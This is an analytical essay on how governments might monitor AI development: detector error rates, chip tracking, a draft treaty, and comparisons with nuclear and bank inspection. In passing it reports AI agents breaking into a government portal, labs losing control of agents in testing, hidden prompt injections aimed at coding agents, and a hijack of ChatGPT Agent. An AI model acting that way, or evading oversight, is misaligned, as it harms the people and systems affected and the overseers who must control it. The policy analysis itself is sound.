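An agency looking for dangerous research would have to judge half-finished work, often with no description. It would most need to find things nobody had built before, so it would have no earlier examples to compare them with. If it looked for anything unusual instead, it would flag most good research.

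AI may well make this easier. A model that writes most of a company's code can presumably read it too, and could ask the developer what an odd passage is for. Barnett and colleagues suggest such automated auditors for AI development, partly because a machine could catch prohibited work without showing everything else to a human. They currently grade the idea "low". Even a much better detector, though, would face a numerical problem.

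### Fifty people among fifty million

Suppose 50 out of 50 million developers are doing prohibited work. Even a detector that catches 99 per cent of offenders and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of everyone else would flag, on average, 49.5 offenders and about 50,000 innocent people. Only about one in a thousand of the people flagged would be an offender.

The general formula is

share of flags that are right = sp / (sp + f(1 − p)),

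where p is the proportion of developers who are offenders (here one in a million), s is the proportion of offenders whom the detector catches, and f is the proportion of innocent people whom it flags. Raising s from 99 to 100 per cent catches half an extra offender on average and changes almost nothing else. Lowering f makes a great difference:

| Innocent developers flagged | Number of innocent people | Number of offenders | Flags that are right |
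|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50,000 | about 50 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 5,000 | about 50 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.001% | 500 | about 50 | 1 in 11 |
| 0.0001% | 50 | about 50 | 1 in 2 |

About one developer in a million is an offender, so for half the flags to be right, the detector must wrongly flag no more than about one innocent person in a million. An agency would struggle to confirm that its detector was this accurate, because it would have to test the detector on millions of people known to be innocent.

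The share of correct flags also depends on the assumption of 50 offenders. With 5,000 offenders, about one in eleven of the original detector's flags would be correct. With none, it would still flag 50,000 people, and the agency's workload would look the same as with 50 offenders.

Human review helps a lot. Suppose reviewers recognise 90 per cent of the offenders who reach them and wrongly confirm 1 per cent of the innocent. About 45 offenders and 500 innocent people remain, so one confirmed case in twelve is right, and five or six of the original 50 offenders have escaped. If the detector's false positive rate were 0.01 per cent, almost half the confirmed cases would be right. These assumptions about reviewers may be too optimistic, because the innocent people they see are the ones whose work most resembles prohibited work, and reviewers may well confuse the same things that the detector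 did. If they wrongly confirmed 5 per cent of the original 50,000 innocent people, 2,500 would be under serious investigation.

If each flagged developer takes a week to review and a reviewer works 1,600 hours a year, clearing 50,000 flags takes about 1,250 reviewers. A government could hire that many people, but this figure assumes that it screens everyone only once a year, which is not continuous monitoring. Monthly screening would take about 15,000 reviewers if the detector made new mistakes each time. The true number might be much lower, because the same harmless projects would probably set off the detector repeatedly and reviewers could learn to pass over them. If the detector judged commits instead of people, the same error rate would produce about 34 million false flags a year from 34.3 billion commits, and reviewing them would take over 21,000 people even at an hour each.

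The reviewers would also need to recognise a danger that nobody had seen before, and most of the people who might be able to do this already have jobs in AI research. Skilled reviewers are already overstretched on GitHub. The volunteers who maintain open-source projects receive so many poor AI-generated contributions that GitHub has compared the effect to a denial-of-service attack on human attention, according to @IT's *AIは企業が使うOSSを救うのか、壊すのか?* (2026). Government reviewers would also lack the maintainers' knowledge of each project.

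Real code scanning produces figures much like the invented ones. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) studied text on GitHub that people hide from human readers and address to AI agents, sometimes to make the agents misbehave. An automatic classifier labelled 1,019 items as attacks. Reviewers checked them by hand and confirmed 32, or 3 per cent. Of the rest, 830 were not findings of any kind, and 101 were instructions that projects had written for their own AI tools. The reviewers also found 11 attacks among items the classifier had labelled as less serious, so it had mislabelled about a quarter of the 43 confirmed attacks.

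In one part of the study, the researchers scanned the introductory pages of the two million most-starred repositories, and the classifier flagged 1,864 of them, or 0.09 per cent. That is very close to the false positive rate in the example, although the classifier screened for other kinds of hidden text as well as attacks. Four of the flagged repositories turned out, on review, to contain an attack. The task was also easier than finding dangerous research, because the researchers could define their target fairly precisely.

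Besides improving the detector, an agency could reduce false alarms by watching fewer people. If all 50 offenders belonged to a group of half a million AI developers, the original detector would flag about 500 innocent people instead of 50,000, and one flag in eleven would be right. Making the detector a hundred times more accurate would bring the same improvement. But the agency would have to know in advance which group the offenders belong to, and universal monitoring appeals mainly to people who doubt that anyone can know this.

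### Acting in time

An agency that let code through and investigated afterwards would often be late. In September 2026, 90 per cent of the pull requests that AI agents had started on GitHub were merged within two weeks, according to @IT, so a longer review would usually end after the change had become part of the project. Developers also choose when to upload their work, so the agency might first see a program on the day it was finished. The time available for review is also shrinking. The Decoder reports that, according to Google, AI agents and developers together completed one complex code migration six times faster than they could have a year earlier.

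Automatic blocking would be fast enough. GitHub's scanner can stop an upload as soon as it recognises an exposed key, because nobody has to make a judgement. If a government used the detector in the example this way, it would freeze the work of 50,000 innocent people until reviewers cleared it.

The remaining option is to hold everything back until someone has approved it. One large platform has tried this for published code.

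### Gitee's review of public code

Gitee is China's main domestic alternative to GitHub. A Shenzhen company, Open Source China, started it in 2013, and in 2020 the country's industry ministry chose it to build an independent national platform for open-source code, according to the South China Morning Post. In May 2022 Gitee announced that its staff would manually review every new open-source repository before it became public. It also made existing public repositories private until they passed review. The South China Morning Post's *Gitee, China’s answer to GitHub, to review all code* reports that Gitee gave no reason beyond saying the change was "forced out of necessity". Gitee promised more staff and better technology to speed up the reviews.

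At the time, Gitee had 8 million users and more than 20 million projects. It is unclear how many were public. If all of them had been, and a reviewer had spent ten minutes on each, the first pass would have taken about 2,100 people a full year. A reviewer could notice a forbidden slogan in ten minutes but would need far longer to understand an unfamiliar program.

Gitee may have been reviewing code to catch slogans. Hao Peiqiang, a software engineer and blogger, told the newspaper that every Chinese platform that can publish content must review it, and that code files can contain ordinary text. He thought the review went against the basic principle of open source, but he understood why Gitee was doing it and noted that programmers could publish elsewhere. If he was right about the motive, the reviewers had a much easier task than finding dangerous software. Gitee, not the government, was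 also doing the reviewing, and the announced policy concerned publication. Developers could presumably keep working in private repositories while they waited, so the policy restricted access to their code more than their ability to write it.

The review is therefore decent evidence that a platform under political pressure can take a country's main collection of public code offline and release it piece by piece. It is hard to say whether the review achieved even its own aims, because Gitee does not seem to have published how many projects it rejected or how long developers waited. It is also unclear whether the manual review still operates. Gitee survived. In April 2025 the database project openGauss announced that it was moving its development from Gitee to a rival, GitCode, and would keep its Gitee repositories as a read-only copy. It told its developers that the move was for smoother access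 (openGauss, 2025).

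## Could it monitor only advanced AI development?

Replying to Joy's call for relinquishment in *Accelerating AI*, the law professor John McGinnis (2010) argued that nobody could monitor advanced AI development. Building a nuclear weapon takes infrastructure and money that few groups other than states possess, and he thought international institutions could not verify a ban even on that. AI research "can be done in a garage", institutions no richer than colleges were doing it, and there were many possible routes to powerful AI. He called verification of a worldwide AI ban "a nonstarter" and doubted that a country could enforce a ban even on its own residents. Instead, he wanted the American government to fund research into AI that would not harm people.

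### What has changed since 2010

Training a frontier model now takes a great many specialised chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 100,000 H100s as an example. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, so 100,000 would cost roughly $3 billion, excluding the building and electricity. A site of that size is hard to hide because of the space and power it needs. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites a tenth as large.

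The chips also come from very few companies. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors that go into them. Only ASML builds the lithography machines that TSMC needs, and two or three companies dominate production of the special memory. China is developing its own supply chain, which complicates this a little. Monitoring these chips could leave nearly everyone else who buys electronics unaffected. According to O'Gara and colleagues, high-end AI chips for data centres were less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced in 2023, or under one in 400,000.

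McGinnis was writing about research, however, and training large models is only part of research. Someone working in a garage can still think of a better algorithm. Compute monitoring can find large training runs, but it is enough only as long as dangerous models require them.

### Following the chips

Compute monitoring would begin with governments collecting the sales records that chip makers already keep, which show how many AI chips exist and who first bought them. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) suggests that officials compare the number of chips sold with the number in declared data centres, and check this against satellite images and electricity data. Barnett and colleagues, who graded each tool's readiness in July 2025, saw no technological hurdle to tracking shipments. But owners can resell old chips, and Barnett's *The Closing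 Window* (2026) points out that smuggled chips may leave no formal record.

The owners of large clusters (groups of chips wired together) would then register them. The register would list where the chips are supposed to be, what type they are and how they are connected, but it would be accurate only if the owners were honest. An international register has been proposed but not set up. Barnett and colleagues grade the job of gathering chips into declared data centres as "medium".

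Inspectors would visit to check the register against the racks. This needs no new technology, and Barnett and colleagues grade both occasional inspections and permanent monitoring of data centres as "high". Counting chips does not show what they are doing, but other measurements help. With 2025 algorithms, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so an inspector who finds chips joined by slow cables can be fairly confident that nobody is training a large model on them. The operator could also declare what each job was, and inspectors could rerun some of them to check the declared results.

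A data centre's owner is often not the developer, so the proposals also involve cloud providers. These providers already know who rents their chips and collect some information about workloads. The new requirement would be to pass that information on. Barnett would go further and limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips, so that they would rent computing power instead. That would keep the chips in a few large buildings, though small companies might object to being allowed to use the chips but not own them.

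The last group of tools would be inside the chips themselves, and O'Gara and colleagues describe four. A chip could produce a tamper-resistant report of how much computation a training run had used, and perhaps of the data and techniques. It could confirm which other chips it was connected to. It could also prove roughly where it was, by answering a question from a trusted server that only that chip could answer, while the server timed the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that replies within two thousandths must be within 300 kilometres of the server. Finally, a chip could require a cryptographic licence and stop working when the licence expired.

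Sources disagree about how close these tools are to being ready. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, holds that the relevant chips already contain the hardware needed for a first version, and compares that hardware to the security features in mobile phones. Barnett and colleagues give on-chip location tracking and on-chip monitoring their lowest grade, which is for tools that lack even working prototypes. A year later Barnett wrote that chip monitoring must advance beyond "prototypes and demonstrations", so either there had been some progress or he was using "prototypes" more loosely.

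Both sides may be right, because they seem to have different attackers in mind. A phone's security features are meant to stop a thief, while a chip that reports on a state's secret project has to resist tampering in a building the state controls. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that mechanisms able to withstand covert tampering by a capable state would take two to five years to develop, with less secure versions possible in months. Over a year later, they knew of no significant progress and still expected development to take two to five more years.

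### A draft treaty

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues, who work at the same institute as Barnett, published a full draft of an agreement built on these tools. The agreement would ban the development of artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The ban would last until researchers could build such a system safely, which might take decades. The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, each with a veto, and a technical body would do the daily work. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

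The draft does not regulate training runs below 10²² FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must report the run in advance, let officials examine all the training code and data, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The developer may use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body can ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft forbids training, with possible exceptions for applications such as medical technology and self-driving cars. It limits further training of a finished model, including one that predates the agreement, to 10²³ FLOP.

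A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. People could keep using those models. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so they limit computation instead and leave a wide margin. Keep the Future Human, which also aims to prevent superintelligence, proposes a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times higher. Such a large gap between proposals with much the same aim suggests that nobody knows how much computation it takes to train a dangerous model.

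Under the draft's chip rules, any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility. Governments would have 120 days to find and register such clusters and would update the register at least every 90 days. Owners of large data centres could keep their chips where they are, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move them into a larger facility and use them remotely. Moving AI chips would require 14 days' notice and official approval, and a broken chip would count as a working one until officials had overseen its destruction. The technical body would track new chips from the factory onwards, and states outside the agreement would normally get none.

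Monitoring inside the declared facilities would be continuous. The technical body would use inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power and network traffic to check that the chips were running existing models or doing approved training. If it could not be sure, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

The largest cluster that escapes registration has 16 H100s. Each performs 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at the draft's standard precision. Scher and colleagues assume that the owner uses a coarser number format, which doubles the speed, and gets useful work out of the chips half the time, which halves it again. The cluster then performs

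16 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second.

At that rate it reaches 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in about two years. An unregistered owner could therefore easily do training that is supposed to need approval, but reaching the forbidden level would take much longer. The ceiling on further training of existing models looks weaker, because the same cluster would reach 10²³ FLOP in 73 days.

Larger clusters that someone fails to declare are a more serious problem. Scher and colleagues estimate how easily authorities could find clusters of different sizes, and the same arithmetic gives the time that each would need:

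| Number of H100s | How easy to find | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Challenging | 2 years | 200 years |
| 100 | Perhaps difficult below this size | 117 days | 32 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours | 12 days |

A since-revoked American executive order required developers to report runs at 10²⁶ FLOP. Finishing a run of that size within a few months would take about 10,000 chips, which the authorities could probably find. Scher and colleagues would forbid runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, a level that a thousand chips, worth about $31 million, would reach in 12 days. They are unsure whether anyone would find that many chips. Their low limit leaves a wide margin against dangerous models, but it is harder to enforce than a high one.

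The draft relies on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers (to whom it offers asylum) and challenge inspections to find hidden clusters. In a challenge inspection, a state would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. However, the Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so as the draft stands China or the United States could block an inspection of its own territory. The other country would presumably find a refusal suspicious, but it would not be able to inspect the chips.

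### Why thresholds decay

A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would not mean the same thing for long. Researchers keep finding better algorithms and data, so the computation needed for a given capability falls. If it falls by a factor of r each year, a capability that takes C FLOP today takes C/rᵗ after t years. Take a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today:

| Yearly fall | After one year | After three years | Time until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough |
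|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²³ | 2.6 years |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 years |

Scher and colleagues use the threefold figure, which comes from a 2024 study of language models. Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. A lasting sixtyfold rate is hard to believe, since after three years the 16 unregistered chips could reproduce a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today in about eight hours. But a government choosing a threshold can't ignore that estimate, and even the slower rates would make a threshold obsolete within a few years.

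Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone reduced the computation needed by a factor of about 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress at the threefold annual rate. Another jump like that could come with little warning. But these calculations all start from 10²⁶ FLOP, and nobody knows whether a model trained with that much computation is dangerous. If the first dangerous model takes 10²⁸ FLOP, bringing that down to 10²⁴ at the threefold rate would take more than eight years.

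Because of this decay, the relevant figures move from the right-hand side of the cluster table to the left. A run that would take a thousand hidden chips over three years today would take them 12 days once 10²⁴ FLOP was enough. Officials could lower both the training limit and the cluster size at which owners must register, but they would then have to find smaller clusters, which are the hardest for them to find.

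Better hardware adds to the difficulty. Keep the Future Human concedes that as chips get faster, a rule based on computing power will catch smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually single chips. A cluster limit that affects almost no private individual in 2025 could one day cover an expensive home computer. Officials would then have to either monitor many ordinary owners or raise the limit and let more capable training go unmonitored.

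### From chips to researchers

The draft agreement tries to stop the research that causes this decay. Article VIII restricts work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also covers methods for spreading a training run across unmonitored sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Some of this research would be illegal, and the rest would be monitored. Applied work such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities.

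Under Article IX, each state would have an agency to keep track of researchers working near the restricted areas, tell them where the limits are and punish those who cross them. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, follow changes in their employment and place auditors in high-risk organisations. This is less intrusive than monitoring researchers' computers, but governments would still be watching people because of what they know.

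Scher and colleagues think monitoring only advanced AI development is feasible because few people do it. They added up the contributors named in announcements and papers for six well-known models and got 2,708. Some companies, including Anthropic and xAI, do not publish enough for their contributors to be counted, so the researchers estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff in all, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical.

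These numbers are small, but Article IX applies to people working in areas "adjacent" to restricted research, who could be a much larger group. Scher and colleagues put attendance at the top AI conferences at about 70,000 and employment at the main hardware companies at around a million. CSET counted over half a million Americans who build or deploy AI systems. The agency could start with the 5,000, but a slightly broader definition could cover most of the others.

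McGinnis's objection still mostly applies here. Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence service to notice a large secret project with many researchers and chips, but they admit that an attempt at a very different approach to AI might involve only a few people with ordinary hardware. They hope that most researchers would avoid forbidden subjects because they want to keep their jobs and obey the law. That seems plausible and would slow progress a good deal, but it would do little to verify compliance.

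### The cost of waiting

In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Barnett argues that governments should prepare to monitor AI development before they decide whether to restrain it. He expects restraint to become more intrusive the longer they wait, because of how AI models work.

Most of the world's AI computing power is currently in relatively few large data centres, so a government would mainly have to watch those. As algorithms improve, it would have to watch smaller clusters as well. If developers learned to split a dangerous training run among many small sites, the government might ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. If algorithms improved so much that a single consumer chip could train a dangerous model, Barnett thinks controlling computation would probably be infeasible.

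The monitoring task would change most once somebody trained a dangerous model. Until then a government can concentrate on training, but afterwards it must also stop people from running the model. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the best open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Training normally creates many copies of the weights, and no developer can prove to a rival state that it has deleted them all. If the weights became public, a government might have to monitor everyone with a small cluster, and even that might fail.

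Barnett thinks the spread of chips is difficult to reverse, and algorithmic progress and the creation of a dangerous model almost impossible. He recommends that governments locate existing stocks of chips, keep chip manufacturing concentrated, and require new chips to report their location continuously to work. He also recommends that they fund research into chip monitoring, make developers report their models' capabilities, and perhaps install resident inspectors. He thinks all of this would cost relatively little today.

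His account of why restraint gets harder is convincing, but he admits he does not know when it becomes impossible. He infers that governments should act early, in case they pass that point without noticing. This advice would sound equally good in any year, whether restraint would remain possible for another ten years or was already impossible. His recommendations also do little about algorithmic progress, because he would restrict research only once governments decide to stop. If he is right about how thresholds decay, tracking chips in the meantime keeps that option open for a while, but the estimates vary too much to say how long.

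Someone who distrusts governments still has a reason to refuse the first step, because wider monitoring could follow. Barnett would answer that the wider monitoring comes from waiting too long, and that halting both large training runs and the relevant research early would avoid most of it. That answer is fair, but it commits him to a much more drastic plan than counting chips.

### Are the tools ready?

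On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow AI development. Their wording implies that these tools do not exist yet, but AI Frontiers, which reported the appeal eight days later, argues that the important ones already exist.

AI Frontiers proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which inspectors from the United States and China would work inside each other's frontier developers, with physical access to offices and data centres. They could read internal messages, code, work logs and records of chip use, but could not change anything. They could also question staff and use AI to search the records. AI Frontiers claims that most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes, so giving inspectors this view would mostly be a matter of sharing permissions. It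 thinks inspectors could then enforce quite detailed rules, such as how long AI agents may work unattended or which skills further training may improve.

The usual reply is that no state would expose its companies' secrets like this, and that the technology for checking computation without revealing them (a later section discusses its privacy side) is not yet robust against a hostile government. AI Frontiers accepts that the technology is immature and proposes to do without it. It argues that secrets already leak when staff change jobs, and that rival states can bribe insiders or break into networks. This argument is somewhat weak, because a company that loses some secrets to spies may still object to handing over the rest.

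AI Frontiers also compares hiding an unapproved training run from inspectors to taking off in a plane without the air-traffic controller noticing. The comparison is reasonable for a large run, because the run would occupy thousands of chips for weeks. It fits the actions of AI agents much less well. OpenAI had full access to its own records and still took 54 days to notice that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government portal. A foreign inspector with the same access and less knowledge of the company would probably not have been quicker.

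Verification researchers sound more cautious. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists how to monitor known chips during a halt as an open question. O'Gara and colleagues say that chip-based mechanisms need better protection against tampering, stronger privacy safeguards and designs that work across many kinds of chip and network. Barnett wants monitoring that can withstand attacks by states, but he does not think it exists.

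Yet Scher and colleagues believe that their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, and they too would begin with human inspectors on site. So the two camps agree more than they seem to about training, and differ mainly over what governments would have to accept while the tools are crude. Whole-lab inspection would let a rival read nearly everything. Barnett describes such full visibility as one fallback if states do not trust the monitoring equipment, and switching off or disconnecting the chips as the last resort, which would also stop all the useful work they were doing.

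Neither camp has a settled method for monitoring inference. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how hard it would be to check that an existing model is not doing forbidden work, such as research towards a more powerful successor. They could set the problem aside because, in August 2025, it was not obvious that existing models could contribute much to that research. A year later, AI Frontiers described AI systems designing their own successors as the most dangerous path for AI development. Under its proposal, inspectors would have to restrict this by working out what the busiest chips were being used for.

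## How closely do governments already watch AI developers and other risky industries?

Several of the proposals for AI include resident inspectors, who already work at American nuclear plants and inside the largest American banks. No government appears to have resident inspectors at an AI company. AI developers mostly send officials documents, and in some countries they let officials test a model before release. The table compares the main regimes, including one that no longer exists.

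| Regime | What officials see | How often | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident inspectors at US nuclear plants | The plant, its records and its staff | Daily | Report problems; their agency can fine the operator or order a shutdown |
| Examiners in large US banks | Nearly all of the bank's business | All year round | Demand changes; their agency can fine the bank or restrict its business |
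| US executive order of 2023 (revoked) | Reports on large training runs, chip clusters and safety tests | Quarterly, under a draft rule | Enforce the reporting |
| EU AI Act | Documents, and the model itself if the Commission insists | On request, and after serious incidents | Fine the developer or restrict the model |
| California's SB 53 | Safety plans, risk summaries and incident reports | About every three months, and after incidents | Sue for up to $1 million per violation |
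| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Safety plans and incident reports | Mainly after incidents | Seek penalties of up to $3 million |
| Chinese filing rules | A safety assessment and details of the training data | Before public launch, then on demand | Refuse the filing or suspend the service |
| US pre-release testing | A nearly finished model, if the developer agrees | Around each major release | Officially nothing, though officials have held back releases |

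### Nuclear plants

America's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear plants since the late 1970s. It normally assigns at least two to each site, so the country's 54 or so plants have somewhat more than a hundred. Federal regulations entitle inspectors to free office space and the same immediate access as regular employees. Plant staff may not warn each other that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks them to. The inspectors walk round the plant, sit in on meetings and read the operator's records of faults. They normally leave a site within seven years so that they don't become too friendly with the people they inspect. The plants pay for nearly all of this, because the law requires the NRC to recover most of its budget through fees.

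The best-known failure came to light in March 2002 at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. Boric acid in leaking cooling water had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, and only a steel lining about a centimetre thick still held the coolant in. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2004 that the resident inspectors had seen some of the signs, including acid deposits on the lid and air filters clogged with boric acid. They didn't know that these could point to a serious problem, so they didn't fully report them to colleagues who might have recognised it.

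### Banks

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, told Congress in 2012 that it had about 65 examiners on site at JPMorgan Chase, reviewing nearly every part of its business. By law, examiners may look into all of a bank's affairs and question its staff under oath. The banks pay for the OCC through regular assessments.

In 2012, traders in JPMorgan's investment office lost at least $6.2 billion on complicated credit bets. A Senate subcommittee found in 2013 that the bank had left the portfolio out of its routine reports to its regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, and had answered questions with vague assurances. The subcommittee also blamed the regulator's examiners, who had not followed up when the investment office repeatedly broke its own risk limits and had failed to notice when some monthly reports stopped coming.

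Supervisors can also see a problem clearly and still do too little. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review.

These failures do not show that inspectors are useless, because people investigate disasters and rarely write reports on faults an inspector caught early. But a resident inspector at an AI company could easily repeat both failures. The inspector would look for dangers nobody has much experience with, as at Davis-Besse, and would depend on the company for most of the records, as at JPMorgan.

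### What AI developers have to report

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came closest to making American developers report on work in progress. It used a Cold War law on industrial production to require any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to tell the government about the training, who held the weights, how the company protected them, and what its safety tests had found. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

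The order also required anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s, to report its size and location. Scher and colleagues propose registering clusters less than a six-thousandth as large. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed collecting all these reports every quarter, but it never finished the rule. President Trump repealed the order in January 2025 (FedScoop, *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*), so the reporting requirement lasted less than 15 months.

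The European Commission has much stronger powers, which it has been able to use since 2 August 2026. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, which can be before training ends. The developer must also test the model for serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model.

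The Commission can demand documents and, if these are not enough, evaluate the model itself. It can appoint outside experts for the evaluation and ask for access to the source code. It can make the developer restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, and can fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These evaluations are real inspections, but the Commission has to decide to start each one, and it cannot watch the developer's work continuously. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. It probably would not have covered the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack, since OpenAI never meant to release it.

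### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers some internal use of AI models. It applies to developers who have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and, about every three months, send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. They must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

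*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the idea as letting companies design their own safety practices while giving officials the means to check the companies' claims. It credits SB 53 with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and sets up a new office in the state's financial regulator. Illinois's SB 315 goes furthest on checking by requiring the annual independent audit that Charnock and colleagues describe.

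The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls can count without an injury, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The breach of the Medicare portal physically hurt nobody and might not have qualified. If it had, OpenAI would have had to report it to California by about 27 August, two weeks before it emailed Australia. Ziosi and colleagues list serious incident reporting among the areas California still needs to improve.

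On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, accusing it of testing models it knew were dangerous "without proper oversight", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The claims rest on public nuisance and unfair competition law, both much older than SB 53. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

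California's complaint against OpenAI suggests how little the state could see. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta was planning by November 2025 to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". His office opened an investigation in September 2026 and served a subpoena later that month. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that, according to the office, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about those incidents. The complaint says the state received public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

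No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI replies that it published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and told the organisations affected. It also says that every major AI company has found the same problem. But if the complaint is roughly right, a state with its own frontier AI law and the power to issue subpoenas knew little more in November than what OpenAI had published on its website.

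### China

China requires companies to file generative AI services with its internet regulator if the services could influence public opinion, which in practice covers most chatbots. Before launch, the company must assess the service's safety and describe its training data. National guidance lists 31 kinds of risk and calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The regulator can inspect the service later and require the company to explain its data and algorithms.

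Much of the filing concerns forbidden content, as Gitee's code review may have done. The rules apply only to services offered to the public in China, so a company that develops a model and uses it internally does not have to file it. Officials therefore get a close look at products but see little of the research. Chinese authorities may well know more about their AI companies' work than the filing rules require companies to disclose, but outsiders have no good way to tell.

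### Voluntary testing in the United States

The American government has no general power to inspect AI models, so it tests the ones that companies choose to give it. The Biden administration set up an AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department to do this testing. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, though FedScoop found its main role largely unchanged. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), it tests models before release for national security risks, especially those involving hacking, biology and chemical weapons.

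Government testing can be effective. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI later found two previously unknown security flaws in the released product. By combining them with a trick that hijacks the agent, the testers could take over the computer systems it was using and impersonate the user on websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI has an interest in making the partnership look fruitful, but it seems unlikely to have invented flaws in its own product.

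In May 2026 the centre announced that it would also work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. Within weeks, White House officials told it to take the announcement down and to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The centre continued testing models internally.

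Trump signed that order on 2 June. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that he had cancelled a late-May signing ceremony after Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, lobbied against an almost identical draft. The review period fell from the 90 days originally proposed to 30, according to Mondaq's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review Of AI Models*.

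Under Trump's executive order, a developer can ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model", give the government access to it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and help choose those partners. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) gives 1 August as the deadline for designing this process. Arab48's *اضطراب في قيادة الذكاء الاصطناعي يربك رقابة واشنطن على النماذج الأميركية* (2026) calls the programme "Gold Eagle" and stresses that joining is voluntary.

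The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, uses a classified test of models' hacking ability to decide which ones are covered. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that the order sets no deadlines for the government's replies and provides developers with the results only "as appropriate", so a company would find it hard to challenge a decision. By its own terms, the order does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval.

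### The Fable 5 episode

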